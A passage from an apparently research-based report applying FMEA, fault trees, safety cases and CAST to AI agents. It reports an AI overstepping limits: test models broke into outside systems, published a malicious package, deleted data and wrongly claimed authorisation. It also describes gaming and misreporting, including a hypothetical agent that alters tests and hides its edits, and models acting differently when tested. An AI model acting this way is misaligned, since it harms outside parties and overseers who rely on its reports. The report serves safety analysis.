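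The scores are ranks. They put failures in order, but a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", partly for treating such ranks as quantities. Suppose that each step up the severity scale means ten times the damage, and each step up the occurrence scale means ten times the frequency. The altered test then does 10,000 times as much damage as the slow code and happens a thousandth as often, so its expected damage is ten times as great. Multiplying the ranks hides this difference by giving both failures the same RPN. If the altered test had an occurrence score of 2, the two expected damages would be equal, but its RPN would drop to 80, below the slow code's.

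Adding the ranks works better on a logarithmic scale like this one, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The sum is 16 for the altered test and 15 for the slow code, and the one-point gap correctly represents a factor of ten. The 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard includes this sum as an alternative to the product. One drawback is that more combinations of scores can share the same total. Ciani and colleagues calculate a maximum of 75 for the sum, compared with 24 for the product.

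An RPN of 120 can come from 24 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection scores, with severity as low as 2 or as high as 10. The scale is also uneven. About 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can never occur, and the next possible value below 1,000 is 900. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 4 if both are 2. A change in the ranking may therefore reflect only an analyst's uncertainty about whether to give a score of 7 or 8.

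The trade magazine Quality Digest (2020) gives a starker pair of examples. A manufacturer catches nearly all cases of one defect before shipping, but those that escape can kill a customer (10, 8, 3). It ships most cases of another defect, which is a minor annoyance (3, 8, 10). Both have an RPN of 240. Car makers already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, but that rule would not have covered the altered test, which had a severity of 8.

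In 2019, the American and German car industry bodies dropped the RPN from their joint handbook. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the replacement, "action priority", among the main changes. Engineers now look up the combination of the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. An AI company adopting FMEA today has little reason to start with the RPN.

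The table still needs scores, and an AI agent can make the detection score unstable. Corrosion in a pipe doesn't become harder to find because someone is looking for it. If the billing agent began leaving its test edits out of its summaries, the detection score might rise from 5 to 9 even though the company's checks hadn't changed.

### When checkers fail together

Suppose the billing company adds three AI checkers that look for defects in every change. Each misses 10% of defects, and a defect reaches customers only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the defects, or 0.1%, so ten out of 10,000 defects reach customers.

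Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a mistake about tax rules in the text they all learned from. That cause alone makes all three miss the same 2% of defects. Each checker also misses about 8.2% of the remaining 98% for reasons of its own, and by chance all three miss the same defects roughly 0.05% of the time. Together they miss about 2.05%, or 205 defects out of 10,000, which is twenty times the first estimate. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help, because they would all still miss the 2% from the shared cause.

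When one cause makes several components fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to groups of language models, which often share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data. The models' separate miss rates don't determine their joint miss rate. If three checkers each miss 10% of defects, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

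Copies of one model appear to share far more than a fifth of their failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If two checkers each missed 10% of defects and their misses overlapped this much, both would miss about 9.5% of defects, and the second would catch only about one in twenty of those the first missed.

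The 90% figure probably overstates the problem for checkers that work separately, since an agent that receives bad work may fail for that reason alone. In the same experiment, replacing the second agent with a different model significantly weakened the association, but using a model from another company made no further significant difference. Buying a checker from a second supplier therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be independent.

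Different models can still do well together. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and extract the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. On substances with several statements, the best model failed on none of 70 attempts, the middle one on 7 of 69 and the worst on 30 of 70. A majority vote failed once in 70, so it protected against the worst model's failures but did not beat the best model. The models failed together even less often than they would have if their failures were independent, though nine substances are too few to say much about shared causes.

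The rule for combining the answers matters too. If the billing company blocked a release only when at least two of its three checkers objected, even fully independent checkers would let through 2.8% of defects. Checkers with a shared weakness let through 2.05% when one objection is enough to block a release, but then any checker's false alarm also holds up a release. Tunctürk and colleagues add that the program that counts the votes can fail, and adding more models does not make up for that.

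A system is sometimes more reliable when its failures share a cause. Suppose a job has five steps, each of which fails 10% of the time, and any failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent, 41% of jobs go wrong. If all five steps fail on the same jobs, only 10% go wrong. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) sets out both cases. In a fault tree, shared causes raise the probability of failure under an AND gate, where every protection has to fail, and lower it under an OR gate, where one failure is enough.

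A developer can argue that a model poses no catastrophic risk because an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts has judged so. This argument works like an AND gate, because harm requires both that the model is dangerous and that the adviser misses the danger. McDermid and colleagues object that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The same goes for a safeguard that is a modified copy of the model it guards. They note that people describe relying on AI advisers as the most powerful kind of safety argument, but say it also seems the most prone to common-mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time.

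The arithmetic supports them. Even an adviser that misses only 10% of dangerous models may miss exactly the problems that the developer's own tests missed if it shares the blind spots of the model it is judging. Their objection comparing the adviser's task to the halting problem is weaker. It is proven that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but an adviser in a safety argument has to judge only one model.

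Developers can measure part of the overlap. If the billing company planted 1,000 known defects, three independent checkers would all miss about one, while three with the shared weakness would all miss about twenty. Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend recording how agents fail together. In a four-stage pipeline, adding four such joint measurements to an initial ten narrowed the range of possible reliability by 86%. But planted defects represent only the kinds that somebody thought to plant. They also would not expose a model that had learned to behave differently during a test, the case that worries McDermid and colleagues most.

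### Random and systematic failure

Khlaaf's more basic objection to using FMEA and fault trees on AI is that engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random. Radiation or wear eventually breaks an electronic part, and engineers can learn the average time between failures by watching thousands of identical parts. Software failures, such as those caused by a wrong rounding rule, are systematic. Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, such failures have a definite cause, which people can remove only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. A failure rate for software depends as much on the inputs it happened to receive as on the software itself.

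The chemical experiment suggests that language models are no exception, even though they can answer the same question differently each time. The worst model failed on 30 of its attempts at the harder pages, or 43%. It failed every time on three substances and never on the other four, so an occurrence score based on 43% would have been wrong for all seven. This model ran with reduced randomness, and its failures might be less consistent at other settings.

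The altered test's occurrence score of 3 has the same weakness, because it holds only for the mix of tasks on which the agent was observed. If developers start giving the agent harder bugs, or the supplier changes the underlying model, the score may be out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore says that developers should retest the affected parts of a system whenever they change a prompt, a model or a tool.

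One reply to Khlaaf is that most of an FMEA needs no failure rates. The worksheet for the coding agent contains none, and it still showed two failures that nothing would catch. The engineer also didn't need a probability to see that an altered test defeats the reviewer as well. Pan and colleagues follow this approach in their AI-FMEA, a table of failure modes, causes, warning signs and controls, with no scores. For unsafe actions by an agent, for example, the causes include excess permissions and mistaken targets, the warning signs include attempts to use credentials, and the controls include an independent gate that the action must pass.

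Khlaaf leaves some room for this by allowing FMEA for component defects as one step in a wider assessment. But the reply deals only with rates, and Khlaaf also objects, as Carlucci and colleagues do, that a list of failed parts leaves out harm that arises from interactions between them. Pan and colleagues themselves describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that failures in AI agents rarely stay within one component and often begin where a model's output meets ordinary program code. An analyst can add a row for each handoff, as Pan and colleagues do for groups of agents, but must first suspect that the handoff could be a problem.

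### Who has tried FMEA on AI

An FMEA traces each of a system's failure modes to its causes, effects and controls. Many AI papers list "failure modes" without doing this, partly because the phrase has a looser meaning in AI.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues studied FMEA through interviews, without carrying one out. In the summer of 2022, they spoke to 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. After a five-minute introduction that used a car tyre as the example, all but one discussed FMEA for about ten minutes. Many liked the ordered steps. They could readily name failure modes, such as a chatbot giving worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted that they could find them all.

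The interviewees had more trouble with the first step, listing functions. One research scientist pointed out that a large model has no clear internal boundaries along which to divide it. Another, speaking about risk assessment in general, said that you could not tell whether a future risk was 10% or 90% likely, which is also Khlaaf's objection. None of the 30 had expertise in safety engineering, so the interviews show that FMEA appeals to people without that expertise, but they don't show whether it works.

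Rismani and colleagues also cite earlier work on fairness that went further than borrowing the phrase. One publication illustrated how FMEA could uncover unfairness in machine learning, and another used it to propose an analysis of "social failure modes". But an illustration and a proposal are weak evidence that the method finds problems a team would otherwise miss.

Among recent works on AI agents, the table by Pan and colleagues is the closest to an FMEA. It has most of the right columns, but it covers AI systems in general, so a company would have to fill in the effects on its own customers. Others are further away:

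- *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examines records of agents at work and uses "failure modes" for recurring patterns of behaviour. It borrows the phrase.
- *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* classifies faults, symptoms and root causes in agent software. It is not an FMEA, but it could supply much of the "possible cause" column.
- *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) groups agent failures and rates their severity. The ratings are the authors' own illustrative judgements, and they count how detectable a failure is as part of its severity, which FMEA scores separately. It borrows the phrase and a little of the method.

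*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to sort warnings from a running system rather than to look for failures at the design stage. It replaces the detection score with exposure, meaning how widely and for how long a failure has effects. The test system processed 120 bundles of audit documents, some with planted errors, in 220 runs. The sorting rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 serious ones to people, which saves a lot of effort. However, the monitors could not distinguish bundles with planted errors from clean ones, so people reading the 243 findings would have learned about faults in how the system was put together and little about errors in the documents.

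Some engineers also use AI to write FMEAs. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up drafting and suggest failure modes, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the results. If a company used a model to draft the FMEA for an agent built on that model, the draft might omit the failures that the agent was least able to detect.

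## Turning "the model is aligned" into an assurance case

A hazard analysis or an FMEA can show the billing company how its coding agent might cause harm. The company still has to decide whether to use the agent, which its supplier may have described as aligned. In older industries, engineers support such decisions with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and list cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the later uses.

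### The parts of a case

The claim is the statement the writer wants people to accept, such as "the program rounds every amount correctly". The context specifies what the claim covers, including the version of the program, the country's tax rules and the dates. The evidence is something others can inspect, such as a log of 500 bills that a clerk recalculated by hand.

The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument might be that the 500 bills include every kind of amount the program handles, so a faulty rule would have produced at least one wrong bill. Writers often leave the argument out because the connection seems obvious, but it is usually the part most worth checking. The clerk's log could be accurate and still be weak evidence if all 500 bills came from one town with unusually simple taxes. A doubt like that is called a defeater, because if it is true,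 the claim no longer follows from the evidence.

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy for breaking a goal into smaller ones, such as "argue over each hazard in turn". A circle holds a solution, GSN's word for evidence, which must be a reference to data or results rather than another claim. A box with rounded ends holds context. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and a small diamond under a goal means it has no support yet.

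GSN is common in practice. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. But the basic notation has no symbol for a defeater, so a tidy diagram can leave out serious doubts.

### Rewriting the claim

"The coding agent is aligned" is too vague to be the top claim of a case, because it leaves out whose goals count, which tasks it covers, how long it holds for and how many exceptions it allows. A bounded version for the billing company might be:

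> Over the next three months, this version of the agent, with its current instructions and permissions, will evade a check or misreport its work in fewer than 1 in 1,000 repair tasks on the billing program.

This claim replaces "aligned" with two kinds of behaviour that a reviewer can recognise. It is narrower than alignment, since an agent with bad aims that never acted on them would satisfy it. It is also not a claim about safety, since an agent could satisfy it and still produce wrong bills through honest mistakes. The claim lapses if the supplier replaces the model or the company changes the agent's permissions.

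Five subclaims would support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Can anyone support it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has defined evasion and misreporting clearly | Two reviewers separately classify the same 200 runs and agree | They disagree about subtle shortcuts | Yes |
| The agent's rate in trials is below 1 in 1,000 | At least 3,000 trials without a case | The developer trained the agent on similar trials | Yes, with enough trials |
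| The reviewers would have noticed a case | They find cases that a colleague planted | The agent's own evasions are harder to spot | Partly |
| The trial tasks resemble the coming work | A comparison with the company's past tasks | A new tax rule brings a new kind of repair | Partly |
| The agent behaves the same in real work as in trials, even if it can tell them apart | None that is adequate | It behaves better when it recognises a trial | No |

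The argument rests on four subclaims: the agent behaved well in trials, reviewers could see how it behaved, the tasks were typical, and the agent acts the same outside trials. If all four are true, the agent will also rarely misbehave in real work. If any is false, the conclusion fails. In GSN, the fourth subclaim would get the diamond that marks an undeveloped claim, because more trials can't show what an agent does when it believes nobody is testing it.

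Records of real work would help, since the agent has no trial to recognise when the work is real. But the company can collect them only by using the agent, and good conduct on small repairs does not show what the agent would do with more authority.

### What testing alone can establish

The 3,000 trials in the table come from a short calculation. Suppose that the agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

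(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the clean trials alone don't show it. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claim of 1 in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials.

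Running three million trials is feasible. If each took a minute, a thousand machines would finish in about two days. Checking them is much harder. At ten minutes per trial, human review would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people. The company could use AI checkers, but they may share the agent's blind spots.

Testing is much better at rejecting a bad agent than at showing that an agent is safe. An agent that evaded checks at the 2% rate Transluce found would have only a 0.2% chance of completing 300 independent trials without an evasion, so a few days of testing would almost certainly expose it.

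The bound also depends on conditions that AI testing often fails to meet. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, the company needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000. If the agent always passes or always fails a given task, three million trials made up of 3,000 tasks run 1,000 times each provide only as much evidence as 3,000 trials.

Training can invalidate the bound. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, describes developers running the same tests on many versions of a model during training and using the results to guide further training. If they train until the model passes, the pass is guaranteed and is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of the process and running them once, at the end.

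Older industries don't rely on testing alone for their strictest targets. An aircraft maker can't wait for three billion clean flight hours, which would take one aircraft over 300,000 years. Instead, it tests parts and argues from the design, for example that two systems are independent and both would have to fail. Nobody can yet make a comparable argument from a language model's design to its behaviour.

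### A worked case for a robot maker

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a much fuller case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products.

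They divide this probability among three branches: 1 in 20,000 for harm from human malice, 1 in 40,000 for harm from the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming. These add up to 1 in 10,000, provided that every way of causing harm belongs to exactly one branch. The researchers list as a defeater that they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases, such as a malicious employee who exploits an agent's mistake.

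The draft also has a gap in its arithmetic. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through the agent's direct actions on the company's systems. The researchers allow 1 in 40,000 for the software route, which is the whole allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for direct actions. They say they have not yet set these two allowances.

Testing alone could not establish such numbers. To support a figure of 1 in 40,000, RobotCorp would need 120,000 three-month deployments without a failure, or 30,000 years of use. The researchers instead combine several kinds of support, including physical limits on the robots that no software can override.

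They began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its own use of the same model, arguing that the model was not capable enough at scheming to cause severe harm. RobotCorp could not rely on it because Google DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which customers do not get with the model, and had taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.

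Their case follows Assurance 2.0, a method in which writers record defeaters alongside claims. Of the 18 defeaters in their table, 17 were still open or unresolved. One is that nobody had derived the target of 1 in 10,000 from anything. The researchers responded by changing the decision, so their draft supports spending money on developing safeguards and collecting evidence, but not yet deploying the agent.

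For this case, the researchers assumed that the agent was not aligned and looked for safeguards that would work anyway. They would have welcomed a supplier's case showing that a model is harmless in any setting because it is aligned, but to their knowledge "no such case exists".

### How AI developers came to use safety cases

Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mainly through two papers in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, took the structure of their framework partly from FMEA and sorted the possible arguments into four types:

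- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** existing safeguards would prevent the model from causing a catastrophe.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model won't cause a catastrophe, because it behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

"The model is aligned" is closest to a trustworthiness argument. McDermid and colleagues note that developers are expected to change arguments as models become more powerful. An inability argument is the simplest, but it stops working once a model is capable enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues think it will probably soon fail for the strongest models. Developers then need another kind of argument just when mistakes would do the most harm.

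Clymer and colleagues dealt only with catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so the wrong bills would fall outside their framework. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also concentrated on the most capable systems, because these are among the most likely to pose severe risks. They acknowledged that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for such a system would look like.

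The UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in the same year. Its researchers drafted a template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks, and sketched a control case. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus took their definitions of a safety case from the two 2024 papers.

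### What the leading companies require

Three leading developers had set different requirements by late 2026. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

| Company | Document | When | Must it argue that the model is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report on threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk | Every three to six months | Not in general; it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks |
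| Google | A safety case, to inform an assessment of the remaining risk | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Yes |
| OpenAI | Structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case | Before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning | Not yet; it is still writing the framework |

Anthropic promised more in its earlier policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under its policy in early 2026, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. That February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage. It said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder.

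Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but says it cannot commit to this alone, because a company that paused might be overtaken by less careful ones. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it does promise to require such an argument and to delay development if necessary.

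Google's framework also has lower "tracked" levels, at which a model needs an assessment of remaining risk but not necessarily a safety case. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that a scheming model would need. Google treats a model that reaches neither these levels nor the higher ones as acceptable because it should lack the capabilities to do serious harm, which is a simple inability argument.

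In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after a security incident, had put its largest planned run on hold, and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

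Outside checks are still limited. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report on a model past its threshold for automated research omits information that outsiders would need, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concludes that Google still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

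### What safety engineers found missing

In 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York examined the research behind these policies. They support using safety cases for AI, but argue that alignment researchers adopted the name without much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers mostly wrote about safety cases that a developer would assemble once the model existed, to justify releasing it. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and revise it until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. Manufacturers do test aircraft, for example by firing birds at engines, but an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed those tests.

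An assurance case written at the end of development can't easily change the design. In the billing example, starting the case early might have led the supplier to stop rewarding its agent for altering tests, whereas a case begun the week before release could only report how often the agent altered them.

Feakins and colleagues also found no consistent way of identifying hazards. Engineers normally list what could go wrong, then assess how severe each hazard is, and build the argument around the list. Clymer and colleagues instead began with their threshold for a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when the expected damage passes that threshold, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who would decide.

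Some of the published cases also lack arguments. In one, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough, so readers can't challenge the reasoning. If the evidence was a set of failed hacking tasks, the argument would have to show that the tasks were no harder than real attacks, that the testers elicited the model's best performance, and that the model did not deliberately underperform.

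These criticisms are fair for the 2024 research, but the first is becoming less true of the companies. OpenAI now wants documentation before it continues training, and Google says it manages risk at various points before and after release. Neither practice is a full safety case that begins with the design.

Feakins and colleagues give an example in GSN whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by examining two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they set out safeguards that cover the system's whole life, in development, at deployment and afterwards. But the goal does not specify an application or a period, although their definition of a safety case requires a particular application and environment. Two hazardous events also can't support a claim about every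 catastrophe, so the example works better as an illustration of structure.

It also shows how much stronger the evidence needs to be. For deceptive alignment, it mentions a training method with which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggests that the developer might accept the remaining risk. A rate of 1% is 10,000 times as high as 1 in a million.

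British engineers decide whether to accept a remaining risk by asking if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend this test partly because the usual way of combining probability and severity does not work for human extinction. If the severity is treated as infinite, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite. The test still requires a difficult judgment about what cost would be disproportionate to a small reduction in the chance of extinction.

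### When a case becomes paperwork

Safety engineers have their own doubts about safety cases, partly because of the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork and had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

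Leveson gave a more general explanation in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias, and care and honesty don't prevent it. Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as they already do in hazard analysis.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would distort their thinking, and that commercial pressure would make this worse. A company that could not make a good case would very likely go ahead anyway, so its staff would face pressure to produce a bad one.

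Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect all the important evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The reports would not need to conclude how high the risk is. Independent experts would review the reports and any redactions.

Greenblatt also considers the best argument against this proposal. A lack of evidence counts against developers if they have to make a safety case, and the natural conclusion is that they should stop. It seems reassuring if they only have to report evidence of risk, and they control how hard anyone looks for that evidence. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to take strong action. A company could include a safety case in its risk report, where reviewers could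 criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to bad safety cases. This addresses the point about evidence but not the one about incentives. An industry with decades of practice produced the Nimrod's safety case, and the aircraft's owners wanted to keep it flying. AI companies have at least as strong a reason to want a favourable conclusion.

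There is some evidence that risk reports can be candid. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote in a review of Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 that the company had disclosed alarming information when it did not have to. One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that the name of the document would much affect what researchers put in it, and a single report is not enough to show whether that is right.

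Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. They object that Clymer and colleagues later revived risk cases as an addition to safety cases, when their inventors had meant them as a replacement. The objection is correct about the history, but a second team paid to attack the first team's argument could still counter confirmation bias. Recording defeaters serves a similar purpose and takes less work, although the people who wrote the case may miss doubts that an outsider would raise.

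None of this helps if the decision-maker doesn't understand the case, which is more likely now that AI can write long, plausible documents in minutes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose testing the decision-maker. The manager would have to defend the case without AI assistance, find the flaw in a convincing but faulty AI-written analysis, and keep a list of everything in the case they don't understand, noting whether the decision depends on it. The researchers have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone. At the billing company, the manager's list would have to include how the agent behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Because the decision depends on that, under this method the manager would have to resolve the question, find someone whose judgement on it they have good reason to trust, or not approve the agent on this argument.

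## The 2026 test incidents described in both vocabularies

The billing company is invented, and invented cases tend to suit the method they illustrate. Several real incidents from 2026 are a harder test. In four of them, Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined the models' reasoning in unusual detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

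### Four tests that reached real systems

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products, as is normal when developers measure what a model can do.

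| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, copied user data and deleted records | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
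| An internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | The model used up its token budget |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusions either. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed it, and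 the company found it only in August.

### The alignment account

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents had more to do with how the tests were set up and run than with misaligned models. On this view, the models attacked real systems because they believed the prompt and assumed everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

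The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence that way only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

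One likely factor is momentum. The researchers replayed the run from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning described the target as a real company's website, but the model assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

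Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so these incidents do not count as scheming. It also searched the models' internal activity for doubts that did not appear in their written reasoning, and found weak signs that it considers inconclusive.

### How CAST investigates an accident

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents and near misses. Like STPA, it is based on STAMP and treats accidents as failures of control. An STPA analyst asks how a loss could happen, whereas a CAST investigator starts with one that did. Leveson's 2019 handbook on the method has five steps:

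1. Describe the loss, the hazard, the constraint that failed and the events, without blaming anyone.
2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to enforce the constraint.
3. For each controller, establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what it believed, and why its decisions seemed sensible at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reassessed.
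5. Recommend improvements, and check later whether they worked.

The third step guards against hindsight. After an accident, investigators can easily pick out the one warning that mattered and wonder how anyone missed it. If they stop there, they usually recommend that people pay more attention, which rarely helps the next person in the same position.

### Applying CAST to the four incidents

The CAST analysis in this subsection is original to this report. It relies on accounts published by Anthropic, one of the parties involved, so an investigator with access to both companies might reach different conclusions.

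The losses are that models entered outsiders' systems and copied or deleted their data. The hazard is that a model carrying out an attack exercise can act on systems whose owners have not agreed to take part, and the constraint is that the model must not be able to do so. Four controllers could have enforced this constraint.

| Controller | What it could do | What it wrongly believed | Feedback it lacked or did not use |
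|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Close the connection | The environment was set up as agreed | A test of the connection before each run |
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | Delay or stop a run | The environment was sealed | The same test, and live monitoring of every run |
| Anthropic's training staff | Choose or retrain the model | The chosen version of Mythos 5 was about as well aligned as the alternative | Tests in which a task had no permitted solution |
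| The model | Stop, or stay within the exercise | Whatever it could reach was part of the exercise | A statement of scope, which it lacked, and signs of real systems, which it explained away |

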